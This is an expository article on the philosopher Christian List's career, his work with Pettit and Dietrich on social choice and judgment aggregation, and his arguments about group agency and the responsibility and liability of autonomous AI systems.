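# Christian List: his career from Oxford to LMU Munich and how he came to write about AI

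## Education, posts and honours

Christian List (born 1973) is a German philosopher and political scientist. He holds the Chair of Philosophy and Decision Theory at LMU Munich and taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 2002 to 2020. Much of his early work is about voting and how groups reach decisions. This work connects to artificial intelligence through the idea of an agent. With the philosopher Philip Pettit, List argued that an organised collective such as a firm or a state can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and goals that it acts on. If so, an agent need not have a brain, which raises the question of whether some AI systems are agents too. List has taken up that question, mostly in papers since 2021.

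In February 2016 List told the philosopher Catherine Herfeld, in *In Favor of Mentalism in Economics*, that different kinds of hardware could in principle support a mind. In a human the hardware is the brain, in an AI system it would be a computer, and in a firm it is the way it organises its people. He thought at the time that computer scientists were nowhere near building a system with the cognitive capacities of an animal.

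### Social choice theory and Arrow's theorem

List's original field, social choice theory, is the formal study of how to combine individual votes, preferences or judgments into a group decision. List describes it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Social Choice Theory*, as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. Researchers ask what properties a voting system has, when it counts as democratic, and how a court or expert panel can reach coherent judgments based on its members' opinions. The subject goes back to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and it grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Duncan Black and Amartya Sen.

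Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group has no consistent ranking even though each voter does, and whichever option it picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

In 1951 Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He laid down some modest conditions on any method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

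- It should work whatever rankings the voters happen to have.
- It should produce a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the group should too.
- The group's ranking of A against B should depend only on how the voters rank A against B, whatever they think of C.
- No voter should be a dictator, whose preferences automatically become the group's.

Arrow proved that no method meets all of these conditions when there are three or more options. Anyone who wants a democratic procedure therefore has to give up or weaken at least one, and much of the later literature is about which one.

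List adopted Arrow's method of writing down conditions (axioms) and then proving which procedures satisfy them. He defended it to Herfeld with the example of the alternative vote, which British voters rejected in a 2011 referendum. Voters rank the candidates, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and those ballots pass to the next choice, until somebody has a majority. A winning candidate can lose by gaining support, which violates an axiom called monotonicity, even though the system looks sensible.

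An example with seventeen voters shows how gaining support can make a candidate lose. Six voters rank the candidates A, B, C; five rank them C, A, B; four rank them B, C, A; and two rank them B, A, C. C has five first places against six each for A and B, so C drops out, the five ballots pass to A, and A wins by eleven to six. If the last two voters move A to the top, A has eight first places, C has five and B has four. B then drops out, the four ballots pass to C, and C beats A by nine to eight. List said that without the axioms one might never have spotted the problem, though he added that "we shouldn't fetishize" the axiomatic method. Cambridge University Press published the interview online in December 2025 in Herfeld's book *Conversations on Rational Choice*. The book also contains a conversation with Arrow, according to Market Design's *A philosopher interviews economists about rational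 choice* (2026).

### Oxford

In 1990 List won the national first prize in mathematics and computer science at Jugend forscht, the German science competition for young people. His first degree was a BA in Mathematics and Philosophy at St Peter's College, Oxford (1996). He then turned to politics, taking an MPhil in Politics at the same college (1998) and a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in Politics at Nuffield College (2001). The CV on his website also lists scholarships from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a German foundation for gifted students, throughout the period from 1992 to 2001.

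List continued to work on philosophy after switching to politics. The two earliest items in his *Complete list of papers* are from 1998 and 1999, when he was a graduate student in politics. One is about whether the problem of translation is an empirical matter, and the other is about whether empirical evidence leaves the choice between scientific theories open.

List submitted his doctoral thesis, *Mission Impossible? The Problem of Democratic Aggregation in the Face of Arrow's Theorem*, in April 2001 and was examined on it in July. In papers from the same period, he explored ways around the theorem. One paper, from 2001, introduces a "zero line" of welfare, a fixed level of well-being. Arrow's framework uses only people's rankings, but with a zero line the method can also take into account whether an option would leave a person above or below that level.

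Another paper, from 2002, starts from single-peakedness, a condition that Duncan Black made famous. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a single line, say from left to right, and every voter likes an option less the further it lies from that voter's favourite. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then produces no cycles. Real decisions often have more than one dimension, and List's paper addresses Arrow's problem in that harder setting. He was still working on the idea in 2013, when he and three colleagues published a study of whether deliberation brings people's preferences closer to single-peakedness. It used evidence from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discuss an issue before giving their opinions.

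### Nuffield, Canberra and the LSE

List spent part of his last doctoral year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a visitor at Harvard's Center for Basic Research in the Social Sciences and at MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy. In 2001 he and Daniel Harbour published a paper at MIT that applied the problem of aggregation to linguistics, where one theory explains the forms speakers use by a ranking of competing constraints.

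Nuffield College then gave him a postdoctoral prize research fellowship (2001 to 2003), and he held another postdoctoral fellowship at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in 2003. The LSE's Department of Government had appointed him lecturer in political science in 2002. He became reader there, the British rank just below professor, in 2005, and professor in 2007.

Until August 2018 List divided his professorship equally between two departments, Government and Philosophy, and his title was Professor of Political Science and Philosophy. He then moved entirely to the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method, and his title became Professor of Philosophy and Political Science. His publications had also been shifting towards philosophy. In the 2000s they were mostly about voting, juries and the aggregation of judgments. From 2014 on, a much larger share were about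 free will, chance and the relation between finer and coarser descriptions of the same system.

From 2013 to 2016 List held a Major Research Fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. These fellowships free academics from teaching for two or three years. Academia Europaea's *Christian List* gives the title of his project as "Reasons, decisions, and intentional agency". An intentional agent, in his usage, is an entity that represents its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. This definition is not restricted to human beings, which is why the topic matters for his later papers on AI.

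List visited Princeton, where Pettit taught, in 2006 and 2009/10, and their book *Group Agency* came out in 2011. In autumn 2015 he was Visiting Professor of Law at Harvard Law School. He and Adrian Vermeule, a professor there, had published a paper in 2014 on what we can learn from honeybees about collective decisions. It built on a model of how a swarm chooses a nest site, which List had developed with the mathematician Christian Elsholtz and the biologist Thomas Seeley in 2009.

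He also edited the journal *Economics and Philosophy* from 2007 to 2012, and since 2015 he has been the Stanford Encyclopedia's subject editor for the philosophy of social science. He sits on the editorial boards of *Mind*, a general philosophy journal, and the *Journal of Logic and Computation*.

### Munich

Philosophy blogs reported in December 2020 that List was leaving for Munich, and he started there in January 2021. His chair was newly created, according to the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. He also became co-director of the Center, whose members apply logic and mathematics to philosophical problems. He remained connected to the LSE as a visiting professor until 2024, according to LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Christian List*. From February to April 2025 he was back at the ANU as a visiting fellow in its School of Philosophy. His paper on whether AI systems can have free will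 appeared the same year.

The new chair covers subjects that he had earlier pursued in two departments. LMU Munich's *Research profile* divides the chair's work into three fields: individual decisions, group decisions (including social choice theory), and the metaphysics of mind and action. It also names some questions of public interest to which the chair is meant to contribute. Two of these concern AI: how far AI systems can be ethical, and what part non-human decision-makers, such as corporations and AI systems, play in society. List typically considers corporations and AI systems together. AI is now an official subject of his chair, whereas at the LSE he had come to it from other topics.

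### Prizes and academies

List won his first major prize, a Philip Leverhulme Prize, in 2007. The Leverhulme Trust gives these prizes to younger researchers, typically under 36, whose work has already won international recognition. It received 137 nominations that year and made 26 awards of £70,000 each, and it recorded List's field as "Decision theory / political philosophy". Another winner was the logician Hannes Leitgeb, then at Bristol, who later founded the Munich Center.

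The following year *Times Higher Education* included List among ten rising academics in Britain. The magazine's editor, Kelly (2008), acknowledged in *A star-studded cast* that the selection was illustrative and not definitive, so it counts for less as an honour than the prizes do. In his profile, List said that social science was "still very much in its infancy" in understanding human decisions. He claimed no immediate practical application for his own work, saying only that it fed into other people's work that might have one.

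In 2010 he shared the Social Choice and Welfare Prize with the economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich, his most frequent co-author, for their work on judgment aggregation. This is the problem of combining several people's yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions into one set of group judgments. According to the Society for Social Choice and Welfare's *SSCW Prize*, the prize honours scholars aged 40 or under for distinguished work in social choice theory and welfare economics. Winners receive a medal and give an invited lecture at the Society's international meeting, which in 2010 was in Moscow. The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tim Roughgarden shared the 2014 prize, according to the list of laureates in Market Design (2022). By then computer scientists, as well as economists and philosophers, were working on social choice theory.

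List received the 2020 Joseph B. Gittler Award for a different side of his work, his book *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019). The American Philosophical Association gives the award for an outstanding contribution to the philosophy of the social sciences. According to the association's *Christian List Awarded the 2020 Gittler Award* (2021), the committee valued how he reconciles a deterministic picture of human beings, as physical systems, with the kind of choice and self-control that people need if others are to hold them responsible. None of the prizes on his CV is for work on AI, but these two were for the theories of group decisions and free will that his papers about AI draw on.

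List also belongs to three academies that elect members for their scholarly achievements. The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected him in July 2014 as one of 42 new fellows that year (Times Higher Education, *British Academy announces 42 new fellows*, 2014). After he moved to Germany, the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities in Munich elected him in 2022 and announced him in its *Akademie Intern* under the heading of philosophy and decision theory. Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy, made him a member of its section for philosophy, theology and religious studies in 2023.

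## The work with Philip Pettit and Franz Dietrich on group decisions

List's theory of group agency grew out of a visit to the ANU in 2000, while he was still a doctoral student. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher whose best-known work is on political freedom, was a professor there and studying why groups struggle to reason consistently. Between March and September List and Pettit wrote *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), for which List supplied the mathematical proof. In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a review of their later book, Sugden (2012) thought the pair were probably still best known for this paper.

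### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed a problem in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which legally requires both a valid contract and conduct that breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Two judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one thinks the defendant is liable. The verdict depends on whether the court counts votes on the two requirements or on liability itself.

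Pettit saw that the same thing can happen to any group that forms opinions on connected questions, and the general problem became known as the discursive dilemma. Take any two propositions, p and q, and three voters:

| | p | q | p and q | not (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

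Each voter is consistent, but if the group follows the majority on every proposition, it accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both are true.

List and Pettit also gave a more extreme example. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise has a two-to-one majority even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

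The votes can happen months apart. A political party might decide in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier decisions affect the answer, whatever most members think about those cuts.

### The List-Pettit theorem

One might suspect that majority voting is to blame and look for a better rule. List and Pettit proved that no rule for turning individual judgments into group judgments meets all of these conditions:

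- It works for any combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- It treats voters alike, so that it matters how many people accept a proposition but not who they are.
- It treats propositions alike, so that if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.
- The group's judgments are complete and consistent. On each question the group accepts either the proposition or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows logically from the things it accepts.

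The theorem holds for any group of two or more people who must judge at least p, q, "p and q" and "not (p and q)".

The table above is enough to prove that no rule can satisfy all the conditions for three voters. Voters 1 and 2 accept p, voters 1 and 3 accept q, and voters 2 and 3 accept "not (p and q)", so each proposition has exactly two supporters. Since the rule must treat voters alike and propositions alike, the group has to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it holds that p is true, that q is true, and that they are not both true, which is a contradiction. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of each, so it accepts "p and q" while denying p, which is also a contradiction.

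For larger odd-numbered groups, List added voters in pairs. One member of each pair accepts p, q and "p and q", and the other rejects all of them. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to "not (p and q)", so the three propositions still have equal support and the same argument applies. For even-numbered groups, an equal split over "p and q" is enough, because the group must then accept both "p and q" and its negation, or neither.

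The proof doesn't depend on a majority being more than half, so it also rules out a two-thirds rule or a unanimity rule. The most debatable condition is that the rule treats propositions alike, which List and Pettit themselves called demanding. Later researchers tried weaker conditions and found more impossibilities. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls the 2002 theorem the first in a long list. According to Grossi and Pigozzi's primer *Judgment Aggregation* (2014), the subject has also attracted researchers in computer science and AI, who study systems made up of many agents.

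### Ways out of the theorem

Real groups often reach consistent decisions, so they must be giving up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit considered each possibility.

Majority voting can produce consistent judgments if the members' opinions follow a certain pattern. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is in the majority on every question. The majority judgments are then the same as that person's, and they are consistent because that person's are. List proved this in his doctoral thesis, and it resembles Black's result about single-peaked preferences. The three voters in the table cannot form such a line. Discussion might bring a group closer to forming one, but there is no guarantee.

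A group can also give some members more power than others. Company directors, for example, have authority to keep the company's positions coherent, though shareholders may revolt if they dislike the result.

Another option is to leave some questions open. Let k be the number of propositions on which the group votes, counting a proposition and its negation as one. If the group accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept, it never contradicts itself. Fewer than one in k members reject any given proposition that the group accepts, so even if the group accepts k propositions, the people who reject at least one of them cannot add up to the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts them all, and that member is consistent. In the table, however, k is 3, so a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes, which with three voters means all of them, and the group ends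 up with no view on anything. List and Pettit thought that most groups with work to do could not leave so much undecided.

They also considered letting the group hold contradictory judgments or ignore what follows from its judgments. They dismissed both ideas because it is hard to see how such judgments could guide anybody's actions.

The remaining solution, and the one that matters most for List's later work, is to stop treating all propositions alike. The group votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them by logic. In the table's example, the group votes for p and for q, so it accepts "p and q", although two of the three voters reject that conclusion. In the company example, the group makes a pay sacrifice that every worker opposes.

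This premise-based procedure works only if the members agree on which propositions are the premises, and logic alone does not settle that. Suppose the group in the table votes on p and then on "p and q". It accepts p and rejects "p and q", so it must conclude that q is false, even though two of the three voters believe q. List examined such cases, in which the order of the votes changes the outcome, in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004).

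### *Group Agency*

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) builds on these results. They ask in it whether a group can be an agent over and above its members, and they start with three conditions for being an agent of any kind. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), restates them:

- The agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
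- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

An agent also has to be reasonably consistent. Suppose a firm's board accepts that demand is rising, accepts that the factories are full, and denies that both are true. It then has no sensible basis for deciding whether to build another factory. By the theorem, the board cannot rule out such contradictions if it decides each question separately by majority vote or any similar rule. It needs what Pettit calls a mind of its own, in that it has to settle some questions another way and may reach judgments on them that most of its members don't share.

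List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on what its members contribute, which means that those attitudes cannot change unless something changes among the members. But the group's judgment on a question need not depend on the members' judgments on that question.

The company's vote about the guard illustrates this. Under the premise-based procedure, the workers' votes on the three premises fix the decision, so nobody needs to ask what they think of the sacrifice itself. Their views on the sacrifice would not be enough to determine the decision either. All three opposed the sacrifice and the company approved it, but if all three had opposed it because they thought the danger was slight, the company would have rejected it.

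Even so, we might be speaking loosely when we say that a firm believes something. When we say that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, perhaps we only mean that its managers do. List replies with an argument from explanatory indispensability, which was implicit in the book and which he later set out in steps:

1. We cannot make good sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as intentional agents.
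2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.
3. We therefore have a provisional reason to believe that these collectives really are intentional agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from the social sciences. Economists model a firm as an agent that maximises its profits, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players in a game. The second premise is a general view about science. Nobody sees gravity directly, but physicists need it to explain what they do see. That is a good reason to think gravity is real, though a provisional one, because a better theory may come along.

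The argument does not imply that every crowd is an agent. We gain nothing by ascribing beliefs to the pedestrians on a street as a group. Workers on strike act together, but List thinks we can explain what they do by looking at the individual strikers.

List applies the same reasoning to individual people. He told Herfeld that if a preference were only a pattern in someone's choices, as some economists believe, it could not explain those choices, because it would be the same thing as the choices. He and Dietrich therefore argued in 2016 that economists should treat beliefs and preferences as real mental states. List told Herfeld that, to be consistent, he wanted to say the same of a company such as British Petroleum if treating it as an agent best explains what it does.

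### Objections to group agency

The philosopher Irina Spiegel rejects this conclusion. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), she argues that only individuals exist, and that they sometimes coordinate their intentions. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation to early humans who had to hunt together or starve. In her view, talk of group agents is a convenient shorthand for descriptions of individuals. Those descriptions might be very long, but they are possible in principle, just as physicists can derive the laws of gases from the behaviour of particles.

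List had answered a similar point in his interview with Herfeld, when discussing whether neuroscience could replace psychology. Two London buses, the 19 and the 38, share part of their route and then go different ways because their drivers have different instructions. An explanation based on scans of the drivers' brains would be more detailed but worse, because it would be enormously complicated and would have to be redone whenever a new driver took over, while the explanation in terms of instructions would still hold.

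In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that we are justified in talking about a person's beliefs and desires because it is hard to predict what the person will do from their neurons, and that it is likewise hard to predict what a group will do from facts about its members. Spiegel quotes this passage and replies that they assume what they need to prove. She argues that we have other grounds for thinking that people have minds, but none for thinking that groups do.

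Her comparison with gases does not clearly help her case, since physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles do not conclude that temperature is unreal. If "indispensable" means that nobody could even in principle describe a firm's behaviour without treating the firm as an agent, List's first premise is probably false. He can rely on the weaker claim that we would miss important patterns if we looked only at individuals. But then his second premise needs more defence, because a critic can accept that talk of group agents reveals such patterns and still deny that this is evidence of what exists.

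Spiegel also objects to the use of the theorem. When a group's votes are inconsistent, she says, we could conclude that its members have failed to form a group view, or we could relax the conditions until they succeed. List and Pettit would agree about relaxing the conditions, since the premise-based procedure does that. She is right, though, that the theorem does not prove that groups have minds. It shows that a group with consistent views on connected questions cannot always form them by applying one even-handed rule to each question separately. List and Pettit need the argument from indispensability to show that those views are literally beliefs.

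List suspects that many people resist the idea because they feel sure that groups are not conscious. He agrees that they are not, but he told Herfeld that whether a state is a belief or preference, in the thin sense he has in mind, depends on the role it plays in producing behaviour, and this does not require consciousness.

Another puzzle is how a group agent comes into being. According to Pettit, individuals become a group agent when they undertake to reason as a group. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) asks how they can do this together unless they are already a group agent. List's example of the strikers suggests an answer. People can act together without being a group agent, so they could presumably set up the group's procedures in the same way.

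### The work with Dietrich

Franz Dietrich trained as a mathematician and is now a professor at the Paris School of Economics and a senior researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, according to the school's *Franz Dietrich*. He received his PhD from Oxford in 2003. His first joint paper with List, from 2004, is about juries whose members all have the same evidence. List's CV records a visit in the summer of 2005 to the research group at Konstanz where Dietrich was working. Dietrich held fellowships at the LSE from 2006 to 2011, according to his online profile, *Franz Dietrich*.

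The 2002 theorem looks much like Arrow's, so people asked how the two are related. List and Pettit compared them in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) and found that neither follows in any simple way from the other. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List treated a ranking of options as a set of judgments on propositions such as "A is better than B". Condorcet's cycle then becomes a case of the discursive dilemma, because majorities accept three such propositions that cannot all be true.

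Dietrich and List then proved a new theorem with weaker conditions than those of 2002. The group may use different rules for different propositions, as long as its judgment on each one depends only on the members' judgments on that one. It must also accept anything that all its members accept. If the propositions are connected closely enough, the only rules that always give complete and consistent results are dictatorships, in which the group copies one member's judgments. Arrow's theorem about preferences, for rankings without ties, is the special case in which the propositions are about which option is better. Other researchers reached closely related theorems, and Mongin credits what is now the standard version to three other pairs of researchers, one of which is Dietrich and himself.

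Their other major paper of 2007, *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, is about people who misreport their opinions to get the result they want. If the three judges in the earlier example vote honestly on the premises, the court finds a valid contract and a breach, so the defendant is liable. The judge who found a contract but no breach thinks this verdict is wrong. By voting that the contract is invalid, that judge can change the majority on that premise, and the defendant is then not liable. If the court voted only on the verdict, no judge could gain by lying, but the court would have no agreed reasons for its decision.

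Dietrich and List proved that a rule is safe from such manipulation only if the group judges each proposition solely by the votes on that proposition, and extra support never counts against it. A group that uses the premise-based procedure to escape the discursive dilemma does not judge each proposition separately, so it gains consistency but gives its members an incentive to lie about the premises.

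In 2025 they extended the study of manipulation from yes-or-no judgments to probabilities, in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of rain at 40% and a third puts it at 70%. The average is 50%. If the third forecaster claims to be certain of rain, the average rises to 60%, closer to the 70% that forecaster believes. The group could instead use the median, the middle figure, which the third forecaster cannot move by exaggerating. But the medians for a set of possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. If three forecasters consider a race with three possible winners, and each gives 80% to a different runner and 10% to each of the others, the median for every runner is 10%, so the group's probabilities add up to 30%.

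Dietrich and List proved that, apart from trivial cases, any rule for combining members' probabilities that always gives coherent results, respects unanimous agreement and has no dictator will sometimes let a member pull the group's probability for a proposition towards their own by misreporting.

List and Dietrich take a more practical view in a paper on questions with many possible answers, such as economic forecasts or directions of travel. In *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation*, List (2026) announced results on how groups can be consistent, resist manipulation and find the truth. He and Dietrich conclude that taking the median answer is imperfect but works reasonably well overall. They add that their analysis is also relevant to decisions by non-human groups.

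Dietrich and List have also written a monograph on the whole subject, *Judgment Aggregation*, for Cambridge University Press. In May 2026 the publisher expected to release it online on 27 July 2026.

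## From group agency to artificial intelligence

List and Pettit introduced the idea of an agent in *Group Agency* with the example of a robot that watches a table top and sets upright any bottle or cup that falls over. The robot represents its surroundings, has a goal and acts on it, so it is an agent, though a very simple one. List and Pettit wanted a clear case before turning to firms and states.

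Others connected groups with AI before List did. He credits the philosopher Migle Laukyte, who drew on *Group Agency* in papers about AI from 2014 and 2017, and the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who wrote about legal personhood for AI in 1992.

### The route to the 2021 paper

The earliest paper about AI that List includes among his publications came out of a seminar. In late May 2016, 26 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss how to build machines that respect moral norms. List organised the meeting with the computer scientists Michael Fisher and Marija Slavkovik and the roboticist Alan Winfield. On the last day, Winfield (2016) explained in *Engineering Moral Agents* that they wanted ethical rules that engineers could build into a machine and verify, and that users and regulators could understand. In their summary in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering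 Moral Agents* (2016), the organisers admitted that machine-learning researchers were "severely under-represented".

*Engineering Moral Machines* (2016), by Fisher, List and two colleagues, compares two ways of making a machine behave morally. Engineers can give it rules and check its actions against them, or they can train it on many examples of right and wrong choices. With rules, they can in principle prove that the machine's reasoning works as intended, but nobody has managed to turn common-sense morality into a complete set of rules. Training doesn't require a complete set, but it does require examples whose answers people agree on, and the trained machine may be unable to explain its choices.

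List presented a format he had developed with Dietrich for writing down moral theories. It specifies which features of the options matter in a given situation, and which combinations of those features are better than which others. One theory might count only the people an action harms, while another also counts whether the action breaks a promise. Both fit the format, which a machine might be able to use.

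In the closing discussion, Kai Spiekermann, a colleague of List's at the LSE, pointed out that people are moral agents without having a complete moral code. It may therefore be unreasonable to demand that a machine have one, and more useful to build machines that can reason about their choices and justify them. List's later account of moral agency is similar.

In September 2017 List gave a talk at a Cambridge workshop called "Artificial Agency and Collective Intelligence". The work he presented became *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which he posted as a preprint in May 2019 and published in *Philosophy & Technology* in August 2021. The preprint's abstract already contains the main proposals, so List had arrived at them before he moved to Munich.

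List says he wrote the paper because anyone who works on group agency will notice that AI raises similar problems, and the long debate about corporations offers a template for dealing with them. The dates suggest that the seminar also played a part. Two of its participants, Andreas Matthias and Johannes Himmelreich, are the philosophers whose work on responsibility he relies on in 2021. This evidence is circumstantial, since he could have found their papers without meeting them.

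### Firms and AI systems as agents

List limits his argument to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions or act fairly freely in an uncontrolled environment, such as driverless cars. A robotic floor cleaner or an automated train in a tunnel raises few new problems, and he suggests that some of these simpler systems are better seen as tools. He argues that the more autonomous systems are intentional agents for the same reason that firms are. He regards a group agent as a special kind of AI system, made of people instead of electronics.

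List supports the comparison with two well-known tests. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that we stop asking whether machines can think and ask instead whether a machine's written answers could pass for a person's. Daniel Dennett's test is whether it helps to take the "intentional stance" towards something, which means explaining and predicting its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. This works badly for a volcano, which we understand better through physics, but well for a chimpanzee or a firm. List expects the tests to agree in most cases, since a system that can imitate an agent will usually behave in ways we can interpret as an agent's.

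For Dennett, anything that passes his test is an agent by definition. List thinks that passing is good evidence, but not proof, that a system has the states that make something an agent. The difference matters for language models because they learn by imitating text that people wrote, so a model may sound as though it has settled goals when it has none. On List's view, we can accept that a model sounds like an agent and still ask whether it is one, although he says little about what evidence other than behaviour would settle the question.

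### Responsibility gaps

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Pettit used the case to argue that we should sometimes hold a company itself responsible, in addition to its staff.

List calls such a case a responsibility gap and adapts a definition from Himmelreich. There is a gap when three things are true:

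- Something that can act, but that we do not treat as responsible, does harm.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for the harm.
- A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would produce responsibility gaps, because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer. He still thinks gaps are possible, because a system might do harm even if everyone involved took proper care.

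List argues that people aren't necessarily responsible for everything an AI system does just because they build, own and run it. He compares them to parents, who help to make their children who they are but aren't usually held responsible for what their adult children do. Designers, owners and operators are responsible for the parts they played, but he thinks their shares need not always add up to the responsibility that a person would bear for the same act. The comparison is generous to manufacturers, who can choose a system's goals and test it before they sell it.

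List does not conclude that an AI system is responsible whenever nobody else is. A hurricane can do enormous damage that is nobody's fault, and it would be absurd to blame the hurricane. He thinks we can hold something responsible only if it meets three conditions:

- It can judge what is right or wrong and act on those judgments, which makes it a moral agent.
- It has the information it needs to make such judgments, or could reasonably get it.
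- It has enough control to choose between its options.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can challenge its decisions and get reasons in reply. List sees no reason in principle why a computer could not meet the conditions too, although he thought no AI system at the time came close.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that having the right capacities would not be enough to make a robot morally responsible. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on how they came to have their values. If somebody secretly replaced your values overnight, you might still reason well, but it would be unfair to blame you for acting on the new values. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's history undermines its responsibility in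 a similar way. They adapt their arguments from the debate about groups, and List cites them as opponents of holding either robots or groups responsible.

List mentions their view without answering it in detail, but it creates a difficulty for him because he wants engineers to build moral judgment into AI systems. On this view, the more deliberately they do so, the less responsible the system will be for what it does. He could reply that founders also write a company's purposes into its charter, and we still hold the company responsible. That would not persuade somebody who rejects corporate responsibility too.

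The computer scientist Jessica Dai (2024) applies List and Pettit's conditions to language models in *Beyond Personhood*. She allows that a model might be able to judge one action better than another, but doubts that it has enough control to act on that judgment. She thinks we should treat AI as the outcome of political processes, in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build, and hold those processes to account. Her doubt about control applies less to an AI agent that can run software and send messages than to a model that only answers questions.

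### The condition for high-stakes uses

List proposes that regulators allow an autonomous AI system in high-stakes settings only if it is a responsible moral agent or its legal representatives take responsibility for what it does. He would also require money or insurance to pay for any harm. He makes a similar proposal for powerful organisations, which should have to show that they can take responsibility before they receive a licence. In both cases, he wants to stop people from escaping liability by delegating a risky decision and then saying that "the algorithm did it".

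List argues that a driverless car needs moral judgment because nobody could specify every situation in advance. In his example, a car hits a child when it could have swerved and broken the mirror of a parked car instead. His scheme also covers how to deal with such an accident.

We would first ask whether the people involved took proper care. If the manufacturer skipped safety tests or the owner ignored a warning light, they are responsible for that. If everyone took proper care, we would ask whether we would blame a human driver for the same collision. There is a responsibility gap if we would blame a driver for failing to swerve, but not if no driver could have reacted in time, because then the collision was an accident.

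The car can fill the gap only if it was able to judge that a child matters more than a mirror, its sensors had detected the child, and it could have swerved. Investigators could learn more from the "ethical black box" that Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017, a device like an aircraft's flight recorder. If the car meets all three conditions, it is responsible, and the insurance or funds behind it pay the family. If it cannot make moral judgments, the family claims from whoever accepted liability when the car was licensed. If nobody did, the regulator should not have allowed the car on the road.

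For systems that are not moral agents, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if not at fault. The legal scholar Michael Da Silva rejects both parts of List's proposal in a published comment, *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022). Da Silva argues that it may be impossible to build a moral machine, and that waiting for one could do more harm than good. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, and if a program does better, Da Silva thinks a hospital should be able to use it even though it has no moral judgment. Regulators can check its performance and withdraw it if necessary.

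List would let the hospital use the program if somebody accepted liability. Da Silva replies that this brings back the unfairness List wanted to avoid. We look beyond individuals because none of them is fully to blame, but strict liability makes one of them pay as if they were fully to blame. Some members of a corporation have at least agreed to take on legal responsibility for it. No one is as obvious a choice for a medical program that keeps changing after its developer has sold it. If we choose the developer's company, ordinary corporate law applies and AI needs no special rule. For medical AI, Da Silva would prefer no-fault insurance, which compensates patients without holding anyone liable.

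Da Silva is right that a responsibility gap does not determine who should pay. But List also argues that strict liability would encourage companies to make their systems as safe as possible. That is a reason to make the people who can reduce the risk pay, whether or not they are to blame. No-fault insurance would encourage safety in the same way only if riskier systems cost more to insure. List's publication list, last updated in September 2025, does not include a reply to Da Silva.

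### Rights and consciousness

Corporations have legal rights as well as responsibilities. A university, for example, needs the right to own buildings, hire staff and sign contracts to do its job. List calls such rights derivative because they exist for the sake of what the university does for people. A person's right not to be tortured is non-derivative, because the person matters for their own sake.

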